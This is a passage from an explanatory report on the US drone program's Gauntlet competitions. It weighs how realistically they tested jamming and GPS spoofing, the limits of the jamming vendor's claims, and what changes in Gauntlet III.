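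Phantom Defense said that no radio-controlled platform had passed the tests unaffected by its systems, which disrupted the control link in some cases and the video or another part of the radio connection in others. This is consistent with DIU's report that all 11 long-distance platforms reached 15 kilometres, because a drone that briefly loses its video may still arrive, and the claim doesn't cover a fiber-optic drone while it is using its cable. Phantom Defense sells jammers, so it has an interest in making them sound effective, and nobody has published detailed results by model that outsiders could use to check its claim.

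The equipment also doesn't fully match the likely opponent's. Ukraine uses Specter to stop Russian drones, so its makers have had to concentrate on the frequencies and behavior of those drones. An American drone would face Russian or Chinese jammers designed to stop Western and Ukrainian drones. Phantom Defense is a good stand-in for a skilled modern opponent, but a drone that withstands its jammers may not withstand a particular Russian one.

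American limits on radio transmissions also made the test less realistic. Phantom Defense said the limits were strict and made conditions different from those in Ukraine. Burkardt had told companies in the spring that such limits would continue to constrain realistic jamming tests. The limits can make some drones look better than they are, because a drone that switches to a frequency band testers aren't allowed to jam will get through the test, while a real opponent could jam that band as soon as it noticed the switch.

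After Gauntlet II, Phantom Defense was invited to further tests in the program. Keeping the same opponent would make results easier to compare between rounds, but companies could start preparing specifically for its equipment. The program would therefore benefit from adding a second opponent with different jammers.

### Whether anyone tested spoofing

No public evidence shows that the Alaska trial or either Gauntlet tested spoofing. Artemis was meant to produce drones that could resist spoofing, but the soldiers in Alaska reportedly jammed control links and satellite navigation. Gauntlet I had no deliberate interference. The request for Gauntlet II covers jamming and the loss of satellite navigation, and Phantom Defense has described effects only on radio links. The organisers kept the detailed scenarios secret, and "degraded" satellite navigation could include false signals, so an unannounced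 spoofing test is possible. A buyer still shouldn't treat a good result in Gauntlet II as evidence that a drone can reject a false position.

Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) describes fiber-optic control as a counter to both jamming and spoofing. However, the cable would not protect a drone's satellite receiver from false signals.

Spoofing matters less when a pilot steers by video and more as drones take over navigation, which the program encourages. The program doesn't require autonomy in its request, but it expects drones with advanced features, such as autonomous navigation to a search area, to do better than manually flown ones. Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. Perennial says its drones are capable of "precise, autonomous engagement". Neither description shows how much of a whole mission the software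 can handle.

Suppose an attack drone uses the same simplified navigation filter as the invented reconnaissance drone and flies itself 15 kilometres at 25 metres per second, which takes ten minutes. A false position that drifts sideways at 2 metres per second would make the drone end up about 1.2 kilometres to one side of its target. Software that guides the final approach wouldn't help if the target never came into view. A contest that recorded only the distance flown would still count the flight as a success.

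### What changes in Gauntlet III

The program released its request for the third round on 28 September 2026 and closed it on 13 October. According to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the program's contracting page, companies will again compete in long-range strike and close-quarters attack, now in more complex scenarios that include underground spaces. They must also integrate both commercial and government-supplied munitions. New entrants start with a written pitch and a live flight evaluation, while eligible winners of Gauntlet II have a separate path. Because the two groups are selected differently, another comparison of success rates between rounds will be difficult.

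The biggest change to the jamming may be where companies can practise against it. In the Gauntlet II request, the program said it planned to provide a "semi-persistent test environment" for the third round, possibly with GPS jamming and other counter-drone equipment, though it described these plans as subject to change. With such a site, companies could adapt their drones in weeks instead of waiting months for the next contest. They could also repeat a flight with the jammers on and off, if the site had permission to run them often enough.

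Before that, the program scheduled a smaller contest for October 2026 for reusable drones that drop bombs and return. It planned to spend $32 million on 1,200 of them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*, or about $27,000 for each drone and its share of the equipment. Jamming and spoofing could cause more trouble for these drones because they also have to navigate back. Terrill reports that the third round should begin in spring 2027 and the whole competition should end that autumn.
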